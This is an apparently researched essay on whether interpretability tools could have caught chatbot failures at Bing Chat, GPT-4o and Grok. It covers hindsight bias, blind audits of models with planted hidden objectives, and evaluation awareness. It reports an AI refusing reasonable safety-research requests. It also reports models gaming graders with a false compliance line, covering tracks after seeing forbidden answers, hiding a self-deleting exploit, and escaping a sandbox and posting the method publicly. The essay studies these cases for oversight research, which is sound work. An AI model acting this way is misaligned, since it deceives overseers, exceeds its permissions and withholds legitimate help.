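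A snapshot test shows only that the instructions have changed, and an engineer might well have approved these, since "Reply to the post just like a human" looks harmless. The engineer would have had to try the instructions on some threads, and the result would have depended on which threads they chose. Direct questions about Nazism might have revealed nothing. When *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put such questions to Grok in the voice of a user who thought history judged the Nazis too harshly, Grok condemned Nazism in the strongest terms every time. That test came more than a year after the July posts, but it shows that a clean result on direct questions may reveal little about how a model replies in a hostile thread.

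The engineer could instead have replayed archived threads that contained extremist posts. The real rate of hateful replies is unknown, but if it were one in 100, 300 threads would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At ten seconds a reply, that would take 50 minutes, or much less if the replies ran in parallel. Hostile threads would have been an obvious choice, given what users had done to Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and what Grok itself had posted in May.

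Internal inspection could have improved this test a little. The inspector could have used a probe to measure hateful intent on each thread, first with the old instructions and then with the new ones. Both measurements are needed because a model also has to represent hatred in order to condemn it. A consistent rise under the new instructions might have given a warning from fewer threads, or from replies that were still civil. But the actual replies were so blatant that the engineer could have caught the problem just by reading them. Inspecting the configuration deployed in July would therefore probably have worked, though it was probably unnecessary. Running even simple tests on every change takes time, but here it would have taken less than an hour.

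### Watching live traffic

A monitor on Grok's replies could also have raised an alarm, probably within the first one or two of the 16 hours. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. If that means between 6 a.m. and noon, Grok had already been posting them for 7 to 13 hours, and it continued for another 3 to 9 while the company investigated. An automatic alarm would have alerted xAI sooner, but stopping the replies during the investigation would have required someone with the authority to switch Grok off before anyone knew the cause.

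The alarm could have been very crude. Suppose Grok normally mentions Hitler in 10 replies an hour. If the mentions are independent, the count will exceed 20 by chance only about once a month, so 60 in an hour would be a clear sign that something had happened. The cause might be a new film about the war, but a person could check by reading a few of the replies.

Automatic toxicity filters can miss antisemitism because antisemites often write in code. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) replaced words for Jews with terms such as "globalist" in antisemitic texts, which usually lowered their scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity rater. The phrase "every damn time" is similarly coded. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) ran another filter on Grok's replies in a collection of over a million posts from March to October 2025. It flagged only 0.09% of the replies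 and found no identity attacks, although the period includes 8 July. They warn that X may have deleted the worst posts before they could collect them. That is probably the main reason the filter found no identity attacks, but it may also have missed coded remarks.

A language model that reads the whole thread should do better. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) found that giving a model the source of a post made it less likely to mistake criticism of antisemitism, or neutral news about it, for antisemitism. Another option is a probe on Grok's activations, which could run before the reply appeared. No one has tested whether the probe would catch coded hatred that a good reader of the text missed.

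On 8 July, xAI announced that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, but the French post about Auschwitz still got through four months later. Live monitoring is still worth having because some of the text that triggers such posts reaches Grok only after all the other checks are done. In August 2026, that text came from users' profiles, which users could rewrite at any time.

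## How can hindsight be kept out of the answer?

Anyone who asks today whether a sycophancy probe would have caught the GPT-4o update already knows that the fault was sycophancy, but an inspector in April 2025 would have had to find it among everything else that might have gone wrong. People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias could inflate any estimate of what inspection would have caught, including the fairly favourable one for GPT-4o. The best protection is a blind test, in which investigators examine a model without knowing what is wrong with it.

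### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without being told the ending. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence saying which outcome had happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

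In one run, students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance. Those who read that the British had won judged it 57.2% likely based on the account. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with a total of 24 reported outcomes. Each outcome seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance an average of 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among those who did not know the ending. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney similarly looks like an obvious alarm now, but in November 2022 it was one post on a support forum.

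Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 more students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who hadn't known the ending, the difference was 8.7 points.

The size of the hindsight effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to replicate the original work. One succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed, including a preregistered study in 2025.

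Experts show a closely related bias when they grade decisions, marking the same reasoning lower if they know it led to a bad outcome. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes a 2023 experiment in which 62 doctors who supervise trainee GPs read about trainees' diagnoses in ambiguous cases and marked them out of ten. The average mark was 6.26 when the last sentence reported that the patient had done well, and 5.25 when it reported that the patient had done badly. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight*, 191 participants, mostly emergency physicians, also rated care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases. Their ratings did not shift in the fourth, which the researchers had written to show excellent care. Perhaps the outcome affects judgments most when the evidence is ambiguous, as lists of feature labels usually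 are.

### Finding the feature afterwards

An investigator studying a past failure already knows which concept to look for, which conversations to run and which features to report. Someone studying Bing Chat today would look for hostility, replay a two-hour argument and notice any feature with "resentment" in its label. Of these choices, only looking for hostility was obvious in January 2023.

Choosing the feature afterwards is especially risky because there are so many to choose from. Suppose an investigator compares the April GPT-4o with the version before it, using a dictionary of 2 million features and ten conversations from each version. If training had changed nothing, each feature's 20 readings would fall in random order. The chance that the new version's ten readings would all be higher than the old version's ten is

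1 / C(20, 10) = 1 / 184,756

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to pick ten readings out of 20. Across 2 million features, about 11 would separate the versions perfectly by luck. (The real number would be lower, because many features would be inactive in all 20 conversations.) With 15 conversations from each version, the expected number falls to about 0.01, so this problem is cheap to fix.

The shortage of failed updates is much harder to fix. Suppose OpenAI has five harmless versions and one that went wrong, and each feature's average activity drifts at random from version to version. Each feature then has a one in six chance of being most active in the failed version, so about 333,000 features would peak there by chance. Running more conversations would not reduce that number. If 200 features in the dictionary concern praise or agreement, about 33 of them would peak in the failed version.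 An investigator who already knows that the update flattered people could pick one of those 33 and draw a very persuasive chart, even though it would show only random drift.

Naming the feature in advance makes the same evidence far stronger. Suppose an inspector names one feature, and it is then higher in each of five bad versions than in any of five good ones. That would happen by chance once in 252 tries. But an investigator who searched all 2 million features would expect to find about 7,900 that matched that result by chance.

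Steering reduces the risk of picking a feature that matches the failure only by coincidence, since a feature that makes a model flatter people is clearly related to flattery. But strong steering can make even a well-behaved model flatter people, so a better check is to test the feature on a failure that wasn't used to choose it. OpenAI's provocative-language feature partly passed such a check when it also ranked first in a second model with a different fault.

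### Four teams and a planted flaw

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a blind test that Anthropic ran. One group of researchers secretly planted a flaw in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four other teams tried to find it.

The flaw concerned reward models, AI systems that score a chatbot's replies during training by imitating human ratings. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude about these mistakes through synthetic documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this.

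The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one team got no training data. After a period of open investigation, the researchers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours. The teams had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours that the cause produced. Three teams succeeded, and the team without training data failed.

The best team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time, according to Anthropic's summary of the game (2025). The researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active SAE features until they found one related to reward-model bias. The texts that activated that feature most were the planted documents. Other investigators chatted with the model or asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some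 wrote the opening of a private note for the model to continue, and its continuations sometimes mentioned reward models. But the successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the documents, because they could then read the list of mistakes there or ask the model for it.

Anthropic found the planted documents just as well by typing the same sentence into a search engine that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning as it did with the SAE. Until then, the SAE had seemed to reveal something hidden in the model. The SAE was more useful for explaining why the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for the recipe returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model bias. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

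Sam Marks later acknowledged in a comment on the post that documents spelling out the flaw were plausibly important to every technique the teams used. When Marks and colleagues had the model generate text from an empty prompt, 2.4% of the texts revealed information about the invented mistakes. Marks expected that roughly none would have done so if the documents had been mixed into ordinary pretraining.

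Success in this game therefore depended mostly on the training data, although four teams are too few to measure how much. The April update to GPT-4o probably came with no such documents. An inspector searching its training data would have found conversations and thumbs-up ratings, but no explanation of how the ratings were changing the model.

### AI investigators

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers replaced them with AI agents, which begin each attempt with no memory of the last one. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to stick with its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the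 agents on the same game, so the success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the planted documents, but failed with one trained on text without them.

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that had been trained only on generic text. The agents had no training data to search, but they still found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one containing chocolate, and read NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. This is good evidence that an inspector can read a motive from activations without finding its source in the training data.

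To keep hindsight out, the researchers chose an investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that had no information about the original game, and they fixed the marking scheme before applying it to all the reports. But some knowledge of the answer still got in. They trained the NLA on a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. An inspector facing an unknown flaw might have chosen the later layer, where the NLA's output never mentioned the motive. The researchers also built the NLA from a copy of the flawed model, which had been trained on the planted documents. An inspector could do the same with a real product, but the product's weights might not contain a ready-made explanation of its flaw.

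In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of flaws. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, deferring to users who were wrong, and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model to hide it, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

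The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the model's internals. It used another AI to write many varied openings, then had the model continue them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

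SAEs did sometimes help. In one group of models whose answers were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with two tools that needed only the model's text.

A failed investigation illustrates hindsight better than any of these scores. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The SAE revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That feature is a strong clue to someone who already knows about the cheating, but the investigator, who didn't, asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one.

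### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a small set of examples about one subject, which can leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 such models, including some trained on false facts and some trained to give bad medical advice. The average difference between a model's activations and those of the original often revealed the subject of the extra training, even on unrelated text. A company that retrains its chatbot on many subjects, from coding to conversation, would probably not find such a clear difference.

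Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, using seven training methods for each quirk. They trained models with the same quirk to show it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original post-training. Activation oracles identified the quirk about 41% of the time across all the trained models, but only about 11% of the time with this method.

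The oracles also did poorly on models that had learned a quirk from another model's answers, identifying it about 16% of the time on average. Mixing unrelated examples into the training data, a common way to make planted flaws more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to a commercial chatbot.

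Planted flaws can also be too hard to find, because crude training damages the model, and a tool that fails on a damaged model can still work on a healthy one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some published test models could no longer hold a normal conversation. One gave yes-or-no decisions about buying cars but gave no reasons when asked for them. Across 19 of the small models with planted quirks, the logit lens tended to reveal the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

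Tests with planted flaws probably make inspection look more effective than it would have been on the GPT-4o update, which combined several broad changes. Investigators in these tests also have a large advantage because they know from the start that something is wrong. An inspector at OpenAI would have had to consider that the update might be fine.

### A fair test of the past

OpenAI could run a much better test on its own old models. Suppose someone outside the inspection team collects 12 versions of GPT-4o: the April update, two unreleased candidates with other faults, and nine harmless versions. The organiser removes the names and dates, shuffles the versions and supplies each one's predecessor for comparison. An inspector who picked three at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of finding all three bad versions. With only the April update and five harmless versions, a random guess would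 have a 1 in 6 chance of being right, so the test needs more than one known failure.

The inspectors may use only tools, dictionaries and alarm thresholds that existed before the rollout began on 24 April 2025. Their knowledge must also predate the rollout, which is harder to arrange because almost everyone who could do the job has heard about the flattery. Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome they already knew, even when he asked them to. An AI investigator whose training data stopped before the rollout would avoid this problem. The model that writes the feature labels needs the same cut-off, or it might recognise signs of sycophancy that an earlier model would have labelled differently.

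Before anyone chats with the 12 versions, the inspectors give an independent referee their estimate p of the chance that each one is bad. They also describe the behaviour they expect and list conversations that should bring it out. The referee scores the estimates by the average of

(p − y)²

where y is 1 for a bad version and 0 for a harmless one, so lower scores are better. An inspector who learned nothing and wrote 25% for every version would score 0.1875. One who gave 80% to the three bad versions and 10% to the rest would score 0.0175. The referee then runs the listed conversations to see whether the predicted behaviour appears. A second team gets the same versions and the same number of hours but may only chat with them, and the gap between the two teams' results shows what inspection added.

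The same design would work for Bing Chat if a copy of the old model survives. For Grok, the organiser would have to shuffle combinations of weights and instructions, because xAI says the weights did not change.

Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI did not mention a test like this in their accounts of the failures, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one since. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exercise, in which a human working with an AI agent identified three deliberately trained saboteurs and cleared two harmless models. However, those faults were planted, and the investigators used the tools of 2026.

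## If anyone could see these failures by chatting, what is inspection for?

Anyone who held the right conversation with Bing Chat, GPT-4o or Grok could see the fault, so a written test always took less effort than inspection and usually worked at least as well. Supporters of inspection can reply that these failures are a poor way to judge it, because its real purpose is to find faults that a model's answers do not show.

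### Visible faults and hidden ones

Suppose a company's behavioural tests catch 90 of every 100 faults. An inspection tool that catches 60 of those same 90 adds no protection, but one that catches just five of the other ten halves the number of faults that reach users. Yet the second tool would score zero on the 90 faults that the tests catch. Sydney's insults and GPT-4o's flattery were visible in chat, so they cannot show that inspection is worthless.

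The other ten would be faults that a model's outputs can conceal, such as a hidden aim or a habit of behaving well only during tests. Anthropic inspected Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025 because it was concerned about such subtle faults, according to the company's *System Card* (2025), which describes its tests of the model.

But why trust a tool with hidden faults if it cannot find an obvious one? When a tool reports that a model has no hidden fault, nobody can check by reading the model's answers. The report is only as good as the tool's detection rate. Let p be the chance, before inspection, that the model has a hidden fault, and d the share of such faults that the tool detects. If the tool never raises a false alarm, the chance that a fault is still there after a clean result is

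p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 10% and d is 80%, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to 2.2%. If d is 15%, the best rate that auditing agents achieved with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and no training data, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.6%. Researchers can measure d only on faults they already know about, whether planted or visible. If a tool missed the flattery in the April GPT-4o, a d of 80% for other faults would be hard to justify.

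This objection shows that inspection needs a record of finding known faults before a company relies on a clean result. But a tool that misses flattery might still catch deceit. A flattering model may have become less candid without representing its praise as false, whereas a model that hides a broken rule probably has to keep track of the rule, the breach and who might notice, which gives a tool more to find. A tool that finds visible faults may also miss concealed ones, because training a model to conceal something may change how the model represents it.

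Neither argument settles whether inspection finds hidden faults in real products. Anthropic's published inspections of its own models are better evidence, though the company chose which cases to describe.

### Does a model behave well because it suspects a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal representation, stated or not, that someone is testing it. It could undermine every behavioural test at once. If a model refuses to help fraudsters only when it classifies a conversation as a test, it will do well on the tests and still help real fraudsters.

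While training Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic noticed the model writing more and more often that a scenario looked like a test. Models rarely misbehave after writing this. Researchers could discard those transcripts and judge the model on the rest, but this works only if the model comments every time it detects signs of a test.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into wrongdoing, the features whose activations had increased most included several for fake, fictional or machine-generated content. In one set of scenarios, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase there could not have come from the model's own remarks about tests.

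They then ran 100 of these scenarios while steering the model away from the idea of a test. They tried 14 directions, ten from SAE features and four from contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Every direction made it mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Steering against ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause it.

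Most of the directions had little or no effect. One or two cases in 100 are hard to distinguish from zero, since a model that misbehaves 2% of the time has a 13% chance of not misbehaving in 100 tries. Eight or nine cases are much harder to explain by chance. In one of them, the model was playing an assistant that had leaked company material and could delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Normally it refused to delete the evidence, and it didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of testing, it deleted the files.

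This suggests that awareness the model did not mention was affecting its behaviour, which the researchers could not have learned from its replies alone. But there are other possible explanations. The steering may have impaired the model's judgement, since it deleted the files without any reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when it misbehaves naturally. The directions might also have contained something about ethics, although the contrasting prompts did not mention right and wrong. And in an earlier, unsteered version, the four features the comparison had picked out only weakly predicted which replies would be bad.

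The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any of the steering. In a set about sabotaging research, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. In a set about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero. So Sonnet 4.5's good results came partly from evaluation awareness, but most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 seems to have been real. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown during training. It suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its principles.

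The same audit used a cheaper way to exaggerate what training had changed, based on the scores that two versions give to each possible next word:

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

If the old version would choose a word 0.1% of the time and the new version 1%, setting α to 1 raises the new version's 1% to about 9%, provided nothing else has changed. This makes rare habits easier to find. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests sooner and more often. It also made the model blunter with users who had their facts wrong, sometimes opening with an offer of a "reality check". Anthropic took this as a sign that training against sycophancy could make a model rude if taken too far. A company could use this method to look for rudeness in an assistant it had retrained to sound confident. The method needs only the scores for the next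 word, not the model's activations.

### How much awareness goes unmentioned?

By April 2026 Anthropic could estimate unspoken awareness of being tested more directly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected partners for cyber defence, reports such awareness in about 29% of test conversations. Researchers first removed scenarios that mentioned testing. An early form of the NLA then described the model's activation just before each reply, and another model judged whether the description referred to a test.

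The figure depends on whether you count individual replies or full investigations, which could contain several conversations. Only 7.6% of replies showed awareness of the test, spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Most investigations included some unspoken awareness, partly because some ended with an open discussion of the test.

The internal readings came first here, because by definition the replies did not mention a test. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to 465 transcripts of staff using the model for coding. It found evaluation awareness in seven of about 2,700 replies (0.3%). The low rate is reassuring, although coding sessions are much less dramatic than most of the tests. A probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the NLA.

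Both tools flagged a conversation in which a simulated bank customer's questions hinted at suicide. The model gently offered crisis resources, while the NLA's output described an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric". The model's reply was good and might have been just as good with a real customer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the measurement more thoroughly on Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so they changed things that should affect that belief. They sampled 50 pieces of text from each transcript and flagged the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 NLA descriptions mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. On ordinary coding transcripts the rate was 4%, and both flagged conversations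 were about designing evaluations.

Steering moved the rate in the expected direction. The researchers also had Claude rewrite test prompts to sound more natural. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. With the rewritten prompts, the rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they tried, though some of the falls were small enough to be chance.

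The measurement therefore tracks something real, but it is better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model suspects it is being tested. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because the 50 samples often missed the relevant passage. The 29% figure for Mythos Preview could also be too low, or it could be too high.

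It also doesn't mean that 29% of the model's good behaviour was an act. When Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from the idea of testing, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. It still misbehaved less than an unsteered Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the same experiment on that model also mainly increased cooperation with misuse. Anthropic notes that suspecting a test may be part of how a model recognises a malicious request. If so, the suspicion would also protect real users, and removing it would make the model look worse than it is.

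In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both reports significant evaluation awareness but no evidence that it rose suddenly. In one test, Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner and reasoned openly about what the "correct" behaviour for the evaluation would be, so its awareness was visible without inspecting the model's internals.

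### Explaining replies that looked wrong

Two of the most useful findings on Opus 4.6 began with strange replies. One concerned the model's early habit of answering English messages in other languages. When a user wrote in English about drinking vodka in the middle of the night, it replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word wasn't the cause.

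The researchers found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language. The model seemed fixated on working out the user's "real" native language from very faint clues. They suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

This is one of the best-supported findings from any of these audits because the researchers found the faulty data. Retraining the model without that data would be an even stronger test. A simple program that compared the language of each training prompt with the language of its reply could also have found the fault, but someone would have had to think of running it, and the researchers got the idea from the NLA.

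The second case shows how easily an inspector can accuse a model unfairly. In an automated behavioural audit, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was lying.

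The researchers used attribution to trace which features had influenced the reply. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that result outweighed the tool's output when it wrote the answer. The deception features became active only after it had written the wrong report. The model had apparently substituted its own result without planning to deceive anyone, then represented what it had written as misleading. An inspector who looked only at the list of active features would have concluded that the model meant to deceive.

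Inspection helped explain both faults, but it did not discover either. OpenAI could have used the same kind of help to work out which of its changes caused the flattery in the April update.

When Anthropic compared versions of Opus 4.6 from different stages of training, it found nothing particularly concerning. On tests of sycophancy, features for scepticism about supernatural claims had become more active, which is a good sign. Features for factual explanation had similarly become more active in Sonnet 4.5. A comparison like this could have warned OpenAI in April 2025 if it had shown such features becoming less active.

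### Trying to please the grader

Training can teach a model to do a task well, or merely to get high scores from the AI model or automatic check that grades its work. Similarly, GPT-4o may have learned to please the users who rated it.

In one training task, Mythos Preview had to complete a job without macros, which are small programs inside documents. It used them anyway and put a line with no function, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. The model did not mention a grader, but the NLA described the line as a "compliance marker" and a possible attempt to cheat detection. Anyone who read the script would already find the false line suspicious, so the NLA mainly added a possible motive. Anthropic did not test whether reasoning about a grader had caused the model to write the line.

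The company investigated this more systematically for Mythos 5, using a somewhat different version of the model. It sorted its coding tasks by how easily a model could exploit the grader. NLA descriptions mentioned graders much more often in tasks where the grader was easy to exploit. Usually they just noted that a grader existed, but sometimes they described the model considering how the grader would see its work. The model almost never mentioned any of this in its text.

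Anthropic supported the finding with other tests. Probes built from prompts about grading gave higher readings on the transcripts the NLA flagged. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning flagged far fewer cases, but the number also rose during training. The NLA detected little awareness of graders in transcripts of staff using the model. SAEs did not detect this awareness at all, perhaps because their dictionaries had no suitable feature.

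The researchers also steered the model away from the idea of a grader. It then less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. Its training reward also fell, which suggests that graders had been rewarding these habits. When the researchers instead made the prompts look more like real use, the habits declined even though the model's awareness of graders fell only modestly, so this awareness cannot be the whole explanation.

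This is perhaps the clearest case of inspection finding something that wasn't visible in the replies. What it found mostly affected the model's style, and Anthropic saw no reason to think it was significantly harming the model's alignment.

### Signs of rule-breaking

Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally broke rules while working for Anthropic's staff and, in a few cases, covered their tracks. The staff and their monitoring software found these cases in transcripts. Anthropic then used SAEs and an NLA to investigate what the model had represented at the time.

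In one case, the model was forbidden to look at database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It submitted that figure without disclosing the leak and deliberately widened the margin of error, writing in its reasoning that the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone reading that line could recognise the cover-up. The activations helped establish whether the search had been an accident. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, but features for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared.

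In another case, the model found a way to edit files without permission and made its exploit delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, it gave the innocent reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The NLA described a "cleanup to avoid detection", and SAE features for strategic manipulation were active. This internal evidence contradicted the comment, although the model had already called its plan "sneaky" in plain text. The SAE and the NLA agreed, but their results are not fully independent, since both read the same model's activations on the same incriminating transcript.

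Steering experiments showed that even a well-labelled feature can be hard to interpret. In one transcript, the model had searched a running program's memory for passwords or other credentials. Turning down a feature for unsafe code made the model stick to ordinary methods. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model was more likely to recognise the danger and refuse. A high reading might mean that the model is about to break a rule or that it is about to decline.

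Emotional labels were also misleading because an inspector who watched only for anger would have missed the risk linked to calm. Steering the model towards calm and relaxation made destructive actions more common. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them less common, apparently because the model reasoned before acting.

Anthropic sometimes started looking without a suspicious reply to investigate. For Mythos Preview, it used features to search samples of training transcripts, and for Mythos 5, it ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. The smaller findings below differ in what drew Anthropic's attention and in how well other evidence supports them.

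| Model | What it did | What Anthropic noticed first | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Refused 14% of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research | Refusals, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported in earlier models | Features for harmful requests were active, and rewording a request often solved the problem |
| Mythos Preview | Searched a computer's files for the marking criteria | A feature for strategic manipulation | The search commands are in the transcript |
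| Mythos Preview | Emptied files because a bug had left it without a deletion tool | A feature for guilt | The transcript confirms the workaround but not the guilt |
| Mythos 5 | Described an image that was missing | The invented description | The NLA repeatedly described the model as fabricating |
| Mythos 5 | Gave up an exhaustive search after one attempt | A probe for breaking instructions | The transcript confirms the early stop, but only the NLA suggests that the model was worried about running out of space |

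In most of these cases, someone who read the right transcript closely could have found the behaviour without looking inside the model. The internal signals helped Anthropic choose which of an enormous number of transcripts to read. Sometimes they helped by luck, as when a probe for boredom flagged a case in which Mythos 5 had copied from a reference solution and presented the result as ordinary engineering.

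One finding on Mythos 5 resembles the signal an inspector would have wanted from Bing Chat. A writer working with the model became furious about its mistakes and sent it abusive messages. The model's visible reasoning was sympathetic and accepted the criticism, but a probe for anxiety flagged the conversation, and the NLA described the user as manipulative and abusive, words that appeared nowhere in the text. If Sydney had represented its users this way while it was still polite, an inspector might have had an early warning. But Mythos 5 stayed civil and the user really was abusive, so a model that understands the situation and behaves well could produce the same reading. Anthropic warns that NLA descriptions show what a model associates with a situation, which may differ from what it is reasoning about or acting on.

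Inspection also failed to prepare Anthropic for the worst behaviour of the early Mythos Preview. The company gave staff access after 24 hours of tests, which included steering the model away from the idea of evaluation. A tester later asked one early version to escape from a restricted computer. It did, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. Anthropic concedes that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them. Monitoring during training had shown loosely similar cheating, but it was unclear what that meant for real use. The company's automated behavioural audits could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the trouble occurred.

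## Can inspection find failures that appear only in long or unusual conversations?

Inspection can find such a failure only if someone supplies a conversation that triggers it or brings the model close to it, because a model computes activations only for the text it processes. At most, inspection can reduce the number or length of the conversations needed. There is some evidence that it can, but nearly all of it comes from models smaller than the ones companies sell.

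### How many conversations would a tester need?

Suppose the retrained assistant is rude only in long conversations, and in just one of every 2,000 of those. A tester who runs 500 long conversations has a 22% chance of seeing the fault at least once. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3/p conversations, where p is the fraction that show the fault, which comes to 6,000 here. If each conversation contains 100 replies and each reply takes ten seconds, the test takes 69 days of computing, or about 17 hours with 100 copies of the model running in parallel.

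A large company could afford to run 6,000 conversations, but making them resemble real ones is harder. If the assistant turns rude only when a user sulks, and none of the test users sulk, running more conversations will not reveal the fault.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. They found a way to forecast rare failures from small tests. Even a request that a model nearly always refuses has some small chance p of getting a harmful answer, and they estimate p directly instead of waiting for a harmful answer to appear. As a test grows, the p of its worst request, the one most likely to get a harmful answer, rises so that −log p shrinks as a power of the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the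 worst of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in requests, so the worst of 10,000 should have a p of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 a p of 10⁻¹.

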